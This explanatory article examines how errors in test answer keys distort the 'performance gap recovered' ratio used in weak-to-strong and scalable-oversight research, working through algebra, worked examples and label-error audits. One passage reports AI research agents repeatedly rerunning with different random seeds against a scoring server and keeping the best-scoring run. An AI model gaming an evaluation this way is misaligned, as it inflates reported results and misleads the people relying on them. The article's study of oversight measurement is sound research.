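# How errors in the answer key affect "performance gap recovered" scores

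## What does "performance gap recovered" measure, and what does it take for granted?

AI safety researchers use performance gap recovered (PGR) to compare methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. PGR is the share of the gap between a weak baseline and a strong ceiling that a method closes, so a method that raises performance halfway from the baseline to the ceiling has a PGR of 0.5. The measure is used in research on scalable oversight, which studies how to give a model reliable feedback on tasks where the people or programs giving the feedback often get the answer wrong.

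Developers steer today's language models largely through human judgement. People compare a model's answers, and training reinforces the kind they prefer. This works well enough while people can tell good answers from bad ones, but less well when a reviewer faces a million lines of code from a model that programs better than the reviewer does. If nobody can check the model's answers, nobody can check whether a new supervision method has improved them. Researchers therefore test these methods on tasks with known answers. They hide the answers from the supervisor, run the method, and then use the answers to mark the results. Those known answers make up the answer key, and every score that goes into a PGR comes from a comparison with it.

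### The weak-to-strong experiment

PGR comes from an OpenAI experiment in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a small language model could usefully train a much larger one. The small model stands in for a human supervisor, and the large one for a future system more capable than humans. OpenAI openly presented this as an analogy in its announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023).

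For language tasks, the researchers split a dataset in half, keeping questions that shared a premise on the same side. The dataset's own answers are the reference labels, which Burns and colleagues call "ground truth". Using the reference labels in one half, the researchers finetuned a small general-purpose model, meaning they trained it further on this one task. This model, the weak supervisor, then answered the questions in the other half, and its answers, including the wrong ones, became the weak labels. The researchers finetuned a much larger model, up to the size of GPT-4, on those weak labels; this model is the student. For comparison, they also finetuned the same large model on reference labels, and its performance is the ceiling. They then tested all three models on the same questions.

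The student might learn to predict its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, because the training rewards that. But a large model has usually learned much about such tasks from pretraining on text. The weak labels may only show it which task to perform, in which case it can answer better than its supervisor. PGR measures this improvement over the supervisor as a fraction of the improvement the same model achieves when trained on reference labels.

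### The ratio

Write W for the weak supervisor's score on the test, S for the supervised score (the student's), and C for the ceiling score. Then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

The denominator, C − W, is the performance gap. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 70% of the test right, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 percentage points in the gap, so the PGR is 0.5.

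A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor. EleutherAI, an open research group that repeated the experiment with smaller public models, pointed out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, scores 0. A PGR of 1 means that the student matched the ceiling model, so it did as well as it would have done with reference labels. In the example, such a student still gets one item in ten wrong, because the ceiling model does too.

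PGR can fall below 0 or rise above 1, although researchers often describe it as running from 0 to 1. It is negative when the student scores below its supervisor. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reported such a case on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Their weak supervisor scored 64.91%, a student trained with one of the standard methods scored 62.22%, and the ceiling model scored 89.91%, for a PGR of about −0.11. PGR is above 1 when the student outscores the ceiling model; in the worked example, a student at 92% would have a PGR of 1.1. This can happen because the "ceiling" is just one model finetuned in one particular way, and a different training method may well beat it.

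PGR uses a ratio, rather than just the improvement S − W, mostly because tasks have different score ranges. Burns and colleagues turned their language datasets into balanced two-way choices, where guessing scores 50%. Their chess task required the single best move, where guessing scores close to zero. A five-point improvement on one is hard to compare with a five-point improvement on the other. The ratio removes this particular problem because PGR stays the same if a change of scoring turns every score x into ax + b. The b drops out of both differences, and the a cancels between the numerator and denominator.

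PGR can also rank results differently from accuracy. In a side experiment on image classification, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old vision network with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two stronger models. One student reached 60.7% and the other 64.2%. The second gained nearly twice as many points, but its PGR was lower (41.5% against 57.8%) because its ceiling was 74.9%, while the first student's was only 63.7%. Whether the second result is worse depends on whether one cares more about the student's accuracy or about how much of its ability the method draws out.

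PGR's common scale also has limits, because the same models can have one PGR by accuracy and another by ROC AUC. No single multiplication and shift turns accuracy into AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. EleutherAI scored its models by AUC.

### What researchers have found with it

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on 22 language datasets (ethics, common sense, sentiment and so on), on chess puzzles, and on the human preference data that OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person will prefer.

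Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, though by very different margins. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, plain finetuning recovered a median of about 25% of the gap. Adding an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective raised that to nearly 80%. This loss in effect replaces each weak label with a blend of that label and the student's current answer (rounded to yes or no), which reduces the penalty for disagreeing with the supervisor when the student is confident. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On reward modelling, where the correct answer is the reply a human labeller preferred, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

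Those figures are from 2023, and the models behind them are long out of date, but the measure is still used. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues made PGR the target for a team of AI agents doing research on their own. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the same study, the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system produced no statistically significant improvement.

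### Sandwiching: the same design with people

The weak-to-strong experiment has an older human counterpart called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. For example, people with no medical training might try to get a language model to give sound medical advice without help from doctors, who would only judge the outcome at the end.

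Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) made the first attempt in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Their participants answered hard multiple-choice questions first with an unreliable chat assistant and then, on a separate sample, alone. The unaided non-experts' score is W, the aided non-experts' score is S, and the experts' score is C. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, these were 57.2%, 75.4% and 90.0%. They did not express the result as a PGR, but putting their figures into the formula gives 18.2 / 32.8, or about 0.55. This ratio does not mean quite the same thing as one whose ceiling is a finetuned model, because its ceiling is expert performance.

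Cotra's proposal has experts review the final behaviour. Bowman and colleagues instead marked the answers against the labels that came with the dataset, which they describe as a relaxation of the original design. This makes the experiment far cheaper to run, but it also removes the only participants who might have noticed that an official answer was wrong.

### Where the reference labels come in

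The reference labels do not meet a uniform standard, though the name "ground truth" suggests one. For a chess puzzle, the label is the best move in the position. For SciQ, a set of science questions among the 22 language datasets, it is an answer from a crowdsourced collection. For reward modelling, it is one labeller's preference. Researchers use these labels in three ways in a PGR study, and an error can affect any of them.

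The most visible use of the answer key is to mark the test. W, S and C are all rates of agreement with the same key, at least when the measure is accuracy. An item is mis-keyed if its answer in the key is wrong, and the key error rate, η, is the share of such items in the test. On a mis-keyed item, a model that answers correctly loses a point, while a model that makes the same mistake as the key gains one. A PGR therefore compares three rates of agreement with the key. Reading it as a comparison of how often the models are right requires some assumption about η and about which models benefit from the mis-keyed items.

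Researchers also train on reference labels. The weak supervisor and the ceiling model learn from them directly, while the student learns from them only indirectly, through the supervisor's labels. If the training labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the test key, the ceiling model has a better chance than the student of learning those mistakes. This doesn't apply to Bowman and colleagues' study, where nobody trained a model for the task and the labels mainly served to mark answers. (Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which the researchers acknowledge departs from strict sandwiching.)

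The most easily overlooked use of the reference labels is choosing which version of a model to keep. A student's accuracy can rise during training and then fall as it starts to copy its supervisor's errors, so the stopping point matters a great deal. In their main language experiments, Burns and colleagues chose it by agreement with weak labels, which a real supervisor would have. When they used the reference labels instead, which they call "cheating", PGR on the language tasks was about 10 percentage points higher. On reward modelling, stopping this way raised PGR by about 5 points compared with training to the end. EleutherAI also used weak labels to decide when to stop training its students and kept the reference labels for the final test.

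Selection can also happen at a higher level, when researchers try one method after another and check the scores in between. Burns and colleagues consulted the reference labels while developing their methods, but held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks as a precaution. Wen and colleagues gave their agents unlimited access to a server that returned PGR scores. Some agents tried many random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run) and kept the run that scored best. The researchers concede that their test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data used for tuning. Repeated selection against an answer key that contains mistakes will tend to favour models that agree with those mistakes.

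### Random and systematic key errors

The harm a mis-keyed item does depends on how the models answer it. A random key error is unrelated to the item's content or to any model's answer, such as when somebody types B for C or a script shifts a few rows of a spreadsheet. A systematic key error is one that some of the compared models are more likely than others to share. Suppose the people who wrote a science quiz believed a popular misconception and keyed several questions accordingly. A small model that learned the misconception from the web will match the key on those questions, while a larger model that answers correctly will lose the points.

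An experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests how much this distinction can matter, although its errors were in the weak labels rather than in a test key. On SciQ, they built simple supervisors whose mistakes the student could easily imitate, because each supervisor used a subset of the language model's internal features that the student used. Students trained by these supervisors hardly improved on them. The researchers then made a second set of weak labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random, so that the student could not predict the errors. Students trained on this second set were substantially more accurate than the labels they had learned from.

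With an answer key, it also matters which of the three models can predict the key's errors, and we can't determine that from the error rate η alone. Two tests might each have 5% of their items mis-keyed, one because of typing errors and the other because of a misconception that only the weak supervisor shares. To tell these cases apart, someone has to find the mis-keyed items and check how each model answered them.

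## Do random errors in the answer key change the ratio?

Random errors in the answer key often leave PGR unchanged on average. Purely random errors turn every accuracy x into ax + b, which shrinks the student's improvement and the performance gap in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them, chosen at random. The weak supervisor answers 700 questions correctly. It loses about 35 points because 5% of those questions are mis-keyed, and gains about 15 because 5% of its 300 wrong answers now match the key. Its score falls from 700 to 680. The student has 800 correct answers, so it loses 40 points and gains 10, ending on 770. The ceiling model falls from 900 to 860. Better models lose more because they have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong answers that could match a wrong key. The PGR is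 0.5 both before the errors (100/200) and after them (90/180).

### The algebra for two options

Let A be a model's true accuracy and η the key error rate. The model can agree with the key because both are right, which has probability (1 − η)A, or because both are wrong, which has probability η(1 − A). (With only two options, two wrong answers are always the same answer.) Adding these gives

observed accuracy = (1 − η)A + η(1 − A) = (1 − 2η)A + η

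Now put the observed scores into PGR. The η at the end drops out of each difference, leaving

(1 − 2η)(S − W) / [(1 − 2η)(C − W)] = (S − W) / (C − W)

With W = 0.70, S = 0.80, C = 0.90 and η = 0.05, the observed scores are 0.68, 0.77 and 0.86, as in the example. With η = 0.20, they are 0.62, 0.68 and 0.74. The gap between W and C shrinks from its true value of 20 points to 12, but the PGR is still 0.5. The cancellation fails only at η = 0.5, where the key is effectively random, every model's expected score is 50%, and the ratio is 0/0.

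### More than two options

On a question with K options, a wrong answer and a wrong key can differ from each other. If both are spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong options, they coincide with probability 1/(K − 1), so

observed accuracy = (1 − η)A + η(1 − A)/(K − 1)

This is still a straight line in A, with slope 1 − ηK/(K − 1) and intercept η/(K − 1). With four options and η = 0.05, the three scores in the example become about 0.670, 0.763 and 0.857, and the PGR is again 0.5.

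PGR can stay the same even if wrong answers cluster on one option instead of spreading evenly. Let m be the probability that a model's wrong answer matches the key on a question where the key is also wrong. Observed accuracy is then (1 − η)A + ηm(1 − A), where A is the model's true accuracy and η is the key's error rate. PGR is unchanged as long as m is the same for all three models.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derived the same line for error rates and checked it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They corrupted 36% of the labels at random, trained a neural network on the resulting data, and compared its accuracy on corrupted and clean labels after each training pass. The points lay almost exactly on the predicted line, which has a slope of 0.6 for ten options and 36% errors. The same line therefore held for worse and better versions of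 the network, as PGR requires.

### The general rule, and automatic graders

PGR is unaffected by any marking error that puts all three scores through the same straight line, provided that the slope isn't zero. The error doesn't have to be in a key. Many tests now ask for free-form answers and use a language model to grade them, and graders make mistakes too. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for this case. If the grader accepts a share q₁ of right answers and rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones, then

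observed score = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)A + (1 − q₀)

A grader that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would give the three models in the example 0.695, 0.78 and 0.865, so the PGR is still 0.5. The values of q₀ and q₁ don't need to be known, but they must be the same for all three models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this a "judge-invariance assumption" and uses it for a related purpose, to correct several models' scores with one set of estimated grader error rates. The assumption is substantial, because it fails if the grader accepts a large model's fluent mistakes more often than a small model's clumsy ones.

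### When one class has more errors than the other

Errors can be random within each class and still be more common in one class. For example, people who label messages for rule violations may miss many violations but rarely flag a message that breaks no rule. Researchers call this class-conditional noise, and it can change a PGR computed from plain accuracy.

Suppose a test has 500 items whose true answer is yes and 500 whose true answer is no. The key wrongly has "no" for a random fifth of the yes items and is right about the rest. The table compares two possible students, each with a true accuracy of 80% and so a true PGR of 0.5.

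| Model | Right on yes items | Right on no items | True accuracy | Accuracy against the key | Balanced accuracy against the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 70% | 70% | 70% | 66% | 66.7% |
| Student that improved on yes items | 90% | 70% | 80% | 72% | 75% |
| Student that improved on no items | 70% | 90% | 80% | 76% | 75% |
| Ceiling model | 90% | 90% | 90% | 82% | 83.3% |

By plain accuracy, the student that improved on yes items has a PGR of 6/16, or 0.375, and the other has 10/16, or 0.625. An improvement on yes items counts for less because a fifth of those items have the wrong key. Observed accuracy now depends on where a model's right answers fall as well as on how many there are, so no single line connects true and observed scores. (Plain accuracy would still give the right ratio for a student whose improvement was split between the classes in the same proportion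 as the ceiling model's.)

Balanced accuracy, in the last column, gives 0.5 for both students. It is the average of two rates: the model's accuracy on items keyed yes and its accuracy on items keyed no. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that it follows a straight line under this kind of noise. Let α be the share of items keyed yes whose true answer is no, and β the share of items keyed no whose true answer is yes. Their result, which they state for balanced error, becomes

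observed balanced accuracy = (1 − α − β) × true balanced accuracy + (α + β)/2

α and β describe the key, not the model, so the same straight-line relation applies to every model's score. In the example, α is 0, and β is 1/6 because 100 of the 600 items keyed no are really yes. Menon and colleagues showed that balanced error is, up to scaling, the only weighted sum of the two classes' error rates that has a straight-line relation for every combination of α, β and class sizes. Plain accuracy has such a relation only in special cases, such as when the flip rates are equal in both classes.

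The same linear formula holds for ROC AUC, which depends on how a model ranks pairs of items. If we draw one item keyed yes and one keyed no, both keys are right with probability (1 − α)(1 − β), and the model then ranks the pair correctly with probability equal to its true AUC. Both keys are wrong with probability αβ, and the model's ranking then matches the key only when it gets the true order wrong. In the remaining cases, the two items really belong to the same class, so the model ranks the one keyed yes higher half the time. Adding up the cases gives a measured AUC of (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2.

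This matters for published PGRs because the main weak-to-strong studies happen to use measures with this protection. Burns and colleagues reported plain accuracy on their language tasks, but their test sets had equal numbers of items in each class. Researchers can balance a test only by its key, and on a test balanced this way, plain accuracy against the key equals balanced accuracy against the key. The table's two columns differ because its test was balanced by the true answers.

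Burns and colleagues may well have needed this protection, because they turned each multiple-choice question into separate yes-or-no items, one per candidate answer, and kept equal numbers of right and wrong candidates. If a four-option question has a wrong key, the candidate keyed as right is always mislabelled, but a randomly chosen candidate from the other three is mislabelled only one time in three. So if 5% of the original questions are mis-keyed, 5% of the items keyed yes are wrong, but only about 1.7% of those keyed no. Random errors in the source dataset therefore become class-conditional errors in the converted one.

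EleutherAI used ROC AUC, so its PGRs are protected in the same way. It left out four datasets on which all its models scored above 0.999, since they had almost no gap to recover. Under the formula above, even a perfect model scores 1 − (α + β)/2, so the random error rates in those datasets' keys, α and β, must add up to less than about 0.002. This limit doesn't apply to any systematic errors that the models had learned to reproduce.

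It is less clear how much class-conditional errors distort plain accuracy in practice. Toner and Storkey trained decision trees of increasing depth on data in which 42% of labels were wrong, with each class mislabelled as one particular other class. The tree that scored best on the noisy labels had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best tree. For a neural network trained on the same data, however, accuracy on the noisy labels and accuracy on clean labels peaked at almost the same time. Across ten noisy datasets and six training losses, using noisy labels to decide when to stop training worked about as well as using clean labels in 93% of settings. This is encouraging for deciding when to stop, but it is weaker evidence about PGR, which depends on the distances between scores as well as on which score is highest.

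### Numerical answers and excess risk

Theoretical work often defines PGR in a way that leaves label noise out from the start. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, studied weak-to-strong training on tasks with numerical answers. In their model, each label is the true value plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². They score a model by its excess risk (ER), the average squared distance between its predictions and the true values. Lower is better, so the order of subtraction changes:

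PGR = (ER of weak − ER of student) / (ER of weak − ER of ceiling)

Researchers can't compute excess risk on real data, because the true values are unknown, but they can compute the mean squared error against the labels. Its expected value is the excess risk plus σ², the irreducible error that remains even if a model predicts every true value exactly. Since σ² is the same for all three models, it cancels out of both differences, and the PGR from measured errors matches the one from excess risk. For example, when σ² is 0.04, excess risks of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 become measured errors of 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05, and the PGR is 0.5 either way. The gap also stays the same size, because the line relating measured error to excess risk has a slope of 1.

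So when Dong and colleagues tested their theory on estimating people's ages from photographs, they could use ordinary squared error on 3,708 test images without knowing how noisy the recorded ages were, as long as the noise averaged zero. If the recorded ages ran two years too high, a model that tended to guess too high would benefit, by an amount that depended on the model.

Noise does change the paper's other measure, the outperforming ratio, which divides the excess risk of a strong model trained on a small set of reference labels by the excess risk of the student. The noise adds σ² to both measured errors, and dividing one by the other doesn't cancel it. If the two risks are 0.04 and 0.02, the ratio is 2, but with σ² = 0.04 the measured errors are 0.08 and 0.06, and their ratio is only 1.33.

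### What the cancellation depends on

The ceiling has to be a measured score, marked with the same key as the other two scores. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved that a perfect classifier still has the highest expected accuracy under class-conditional noise, as long as, for each class, the key gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. But that accuracy is only 1 − η, where η is the key's error rate. If researchers assume a ceiling of 100% instead of measuring it, the key's errors don't affect the ceiling, so their effect doesn't cancel out of the ratio.

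The errors also have to be independent of how the models answer. This can fail even when no model has learned from the key, because difficult questions are harder both to key and to answer. Toner and Storkey correct for error rates that vary between items by adding a term to the straight line, proportional to the covariance between an item's chance of being mis-keyed and the model's chance of answering it correctly. If this term is the same for all three models, it cancels, like the intercept, but usually it will differ. Suppose that all the key errors in a two-way test are in the harder half, where 10% of items are mis-keyed, and that the weak supervisor gets 90% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half right, the student 90% and 70%, and the ceiling model 95% and 85%. The true PGR is 0.5 and the observed one is about 0.485. Difficulty alone changes the PGR little in this example, but it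 could cause a larger error with a different pattern of scores.

Finally, the algebra describes expected scores, so the test has to be large enough for the measured scores to be close to them. Under Chen and colleagues' bound for accuracy on a noisy test set, a score measured on 1,000 items has at least a 99% chance of being no more than 4.8 points above its expected value. That margin is over half of the student's nine-point advantage in the opening example. For the 5,000 puzzles in Burns and colleagues' chess test, the same formula gives 2.1 points. The bound is a worst case for a single score. Differences between models usually vary less, because some of the chance variation is common to models that answer the same items. Random key errors shrink the gap, so the same amount of chance variation has a larger effect on the ratio.

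## When do errors in the answer key push the ratio up or down?

Errors in the answer key shift PGR when the student's accuracy on the mis-keyed items, relative to that of the weak supervisor and the ceiling model, differs from what its overall PGR would suggest. The ratio falls if the student answers more of those items correctly than expected, because the key marks those correct answers wrong, and rises if it answers fewer correctly.

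### The formula for two-way questions

As before, A is a model's true accuracy on the whole test and η is the key error rate. Let A_m be the model's true accuracy on the mis-keyed items alone. On those items, its right answers cost it ηA_m, and its wrong answers, which all match the key, gain it η(1 − A_m). So

observed accuracy = A − ηA_m + η(1 − A_m) = A + η − 2ηA_m

The single η cancels, as it did with random errors. With W_m, S_m and C_m for the three models' true accuracies on mis-keyed items,

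observed PGR = [(S − W) − 2η(S_m − W_m)] / [(C − W) − 2η(C_m − W_m)]

If the errors are random, each model is as accurate on mis-keyed items as on the rest, and the formula reduces to the true PGR. But randomness isn't strictly necessary. The ratio is also correct if the student recovers the same share of the gap on the mis-keyed items as it does overall. Call the accuracy it would then have on those items E, which is W_m + PGR × (C_m − W_m), using the true PGR. Rearranging the formula gives

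observed PGR − true PGR = 2η(E − S_m) / observed gap

The shift grows with the key error rate and with the distance between E and S_m, and is larger when the observed gap is small. For a true PGR between 0 and 1, the shift can't exceed 2η divided by the observed gap. With 5% of items mis-keyed and an observed gap of 20 points, this limit is 0.5, which is still large.

### The same error rate with different patterns

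The table applies the formula to an answer key with 5% of its answers wrong. The true accuracies are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 in the wide-gap case, and 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90 in the narrow-gap case. The accuracies on mis-keyed items are invented for illustration.

| Which models share the key's errors | Accuracy on mis-keyed items (weak, student, ceiling) | Observed PGR, wide gap (true 0.50) | Observed PGR, narrow gap (true 0.60) |
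|---|---|---|---|
| None in particular (random errors) | same as on the whole test | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| All three equally | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling model only | ceiling 0.30, others same as on the whole test | 0.375 | 0.26 |
| Student and ceiling model | student and ceiling 0.30, weak same as on the whole test | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Weak supervisor and, slightly less, the student | 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.60 | undefined |

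Suppose that, in the wide-gap case, only the ceiling model shares the errors, and 50 of the test's 1,000 questions are mis-keyed. The ceiling model truly answers 900 questions correctly, including only 15 of the 50 mis-keyed ones. It loses those 15 points and gains 35 for matching wrong keys, so its score rises to 920. The weak supervisor's score falls from 700 to 680 and the student's from 800 to 770, as they would with random errors. The student now appears to have recovered 90 points of a 240-point gap, or 37.5%, when it truly recovered 100 points of a 200-point gap, or 50%.

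The ratio rises instead if the student also shares the errors. This could easily happen, because the student and the ceiling model start out as the same pretrained model, which may have picked up the misconception from the web. Both then gain undeserved points over the weak supervisor, and in the narrow-gap case the PGR rises from 0.60 to 0.81.

When the weak supervisor makes the same errors as the answer key, its score is too high and the gap looks too small. With a true gap of five points, the errors in the last row remove the gap entirely, so calculating PGR would mean dividing the student's apparent two-point improvement by zero. Slightly different error rates give very different results. With the same accuracies on mis-keyed items, the observed PGR is 2.2 at an error rate of 4% and −1.8 at 6%.

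### More than two options

With more options, a wrong answer need not match the wrong key, so we also need k, the share of mis-keyed items on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Then

observed accuracy = A − η(A_m − k)

Write D for A_m − k, with a subscript for each model. This is the model's net loss per mis-keyed item. The ratio becomes

observed PGR = [(S − W) − η(D_S − D_W)] / [(C − W) − η(D_C − D_W)]

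On two-way questions, k is 1 − A_m, so D is 2A_m − 1 and the earlier formula returns.

This analysis assumes that each item has one right answer. If a question is ambiguous or has no correct option, the formula has no true accuracy to use, so it makes sense to drop the item from all three scores.

### Large image models and ImageNet's errors

The first large audit of test sets, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), already contained figures for A_m and k. It examined ten popular image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged items whose labels looked implausible given a trained model's predictions. Crowd workers then checked flagged items from each dataset, five workers to an item, and found fault with about half of the flagged labels. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for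 MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw's doodles. It was 2.9% for IMDB film reviews and 5.8% for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

A majority of workers agreed on a different label for 1,428 of the ImageNet photographs. Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 image models on these photographs against both the old and the new labels. NASNet-large ranked first by the old labels but 29th by the new ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. But correcting the labels left the models' ranking on the full test largely unchanged, because these photographs made up only about 2.9% of the test after the researchers excluded images with no agreed label.

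| Model | Gives the right label | Gives the key's wrong label | Net loss, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 59.0% | 11.1% | 47.9 points |
| ResNet-18 | 82.4% | 6.5% | 75.9 points |
| ResNet-50 | 73.7% | 13.5% | 60.2 points |
| NASNet-large | 66.3% | 19.6% | 46.7 points |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracies. Multiplying it by 2.9% gives the effect on each model's overall score. The wrong labels lower ResNet-18's score by about 2.2 points, but AlexNet's and NASNet-large's by only about 1.4 each. They therefore widen the gap between ResNet-18 and NASNet-large by nearly a point and barely change the gap between AlexNet and NASNet-large. AlexNet loses little because it often gives a wrong answer that differs from the key's, and NASNet-large loses little because it often gives the same wrong answer as the key.

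Burns and colleagues also used AlexNet as the weak supervisor in their image experiment, where the two students had PGRs of 0.578 and 0.415. Their strong models were not among the 34. But if the students and ceiling models had net losses between those of NASNet-large and ResNet-18, the extremes among the 34, these known errors could change the first PGR by at most about 0.12 and the second by at most about 0.05. The first is more sensitive because the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling model is only 7.1 points, compared with 18.3 for the second.

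The algorithm that chose the photographs relied on predictions from a ResNet-50, and the new label that workers could choose was the one that network predicted. This probably favours similar networks under the new labels, and may partly explain why ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 came first and second. Northcutt and colleagues leave open whether the larger models had fitted noise in the training labels or whether researchers had tuned them too closely to the validation labels.

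### Finetuned language models and wrong keys

The evidence for language tasks is more direct. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) audited four datasets with yes-or-no labels. One was PAWS, which is among Burns and colleagues' 22 language datasets and in which the task is to judge whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing. A panel of language models labelled 160 examples from each dataset. When the panel disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers independently judged the example without seeing that label, then discussed any differences between their judgements. The original label was wrong for 6.2% of the examples from PAWS, 8.1% from a fact-checking dataset, 16.9% from a summarisation dataset and 21.2% from a dialogue dataset. With so few examples, the rate for PAWS as a whole could be as low as 3%.

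Nahum and colleagues also reported each model's accuracy before and after the corrections. About 13.1% of labels across the four datasets were wrong, so we can solve the two-way formula for A_m. The results in the last column could be off by about 0.04 because the published accuracies are rounded to two decimals.

| Model | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, corrected key | Implied accuracy on mis-keyed items |
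|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, not finetuned | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B (v0.3), not finetuned | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B, not finetuned | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| DeBERTa with earlier training on inference tasks, finetuned | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| DeBERTa, finetuned | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

The models that were only prompted did slightly better on the mis-keyed items than overall, which is close to what random errors would produce. The two DeBERTa models, which were trained on other examples from the same datasets with their original labels, did far worse on the mis-keyed items than overall. The accuracy of 0.30 that the earlier table assumes for a ceiling model is therefore low but not implausible.

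In a weak-to-strong experiment, the weak supervisor and the ceiling model may both have low accuracy on the mis-keyed items for the same reason. If so, the effect on PGR depends heavily on how many of the supervisor's errors the student reproduces.

An artificial example shows how far the ratio can move on this data. Suppose the plain DeBERTa is the weak model, the other DeBERTa is the ceiling and GPT-4 is the supervised model. With the original key, the PGR is −0.03/0.11, or about −0.27. With the corrected key, it is 0.10/0.14, or about 0.71. Nobody trained GPT-4 on DeBERTa's labels, so this isn't a weak-to-strong result, and an error rate of 13% is high. The audit also favours GPT-4, because GPT-4 was on the panel and any error the panel shared with the original label would never have reached the human judges.

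### Preference labels

Benchmarks for reward models have the same problem, sometimes in a worse form. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items in seven benchmarks. Item response theory describes how the chance of a correct answer rises with a test-taker's ability. Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each item, one on which very able models always match the key and one on which they never do, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted better.

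This flagged about 5% of the items left after uninformative ones were removed. The share was 4% in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and under 1% in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It was 32% in one part of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, where the answer key marks a terse reply as better than a detailed one with a factual error added. Models may reasonably prefer the detailed reply if the error is minor. After weighing several strong models' arguments, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of all the flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective.

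Most reward models in the study agreed with the flagged preference labels about 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B did so 78% of the time. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had optimised too closely for them, though they could not test either explanation. Such a model would make a poor ceiling. If each item has two possible answers, its accuracy on the mis-keyed ones would be 0.22, against 0.62 for its peers. If the weak supervisor and student were as accurate as those peers on the mis-keyed items, a 5% error rate in the answer key would lower the PGR in the wide-gap example from 0.50 to about 0.42.

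Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. They first selected pairs whose labels fitted badly with those of similar conversations, then asked a language model whether each label was the wrong way round. Language models trained to follow human preferences disagreed with the dataset on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors in its test set, and on 87% to 95% of the errors that judges from three model families all confirmed.

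So aligned models usually do not share these errors. A ceiling model trained on the dataset's own preferences might share more of them. Burns and colleagues used private reward-modelling data, so outsiders can't check it.

### Easy, hard and ambiguous questions

Audits have found many answer-key errors on both hard and easy questions. On hard questions, errors could be systematic because the people who wrote the key may have made the same mistake as a model. But a large share of faulty items have no clear right answer.

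In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked MMLU, which Bowman and colleagues used for their sandwiching experiment. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, tracing the questions to their original sources where they could. The researchers estimated that 6.49% of all questions contain errors, with rates of 57% in virology and above 20% in logical fallacies and college chemistry.

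Only some of these faults are wrong keys; others are unclear questions, unclear options, or questions with no correct answer or several. In virology, about a third of all questions had a wrong key, and many of those questions were fairly simple, such as one about which description fits a pandemic. Gema and colleagues suspect that a program had misread the source textbook. If so, these errors are probably close to random with respect to a model's answers, since nothing in the question would lead a model to the same mistake.

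A model could still share such errors by memorising the published answers. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the key as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often, which Gema and colleagues regard as possible evidence of memorisation. (An unclear question can have a reasonable keyed answer, so a match on a faulty question does not always mean that the model is wrong.)

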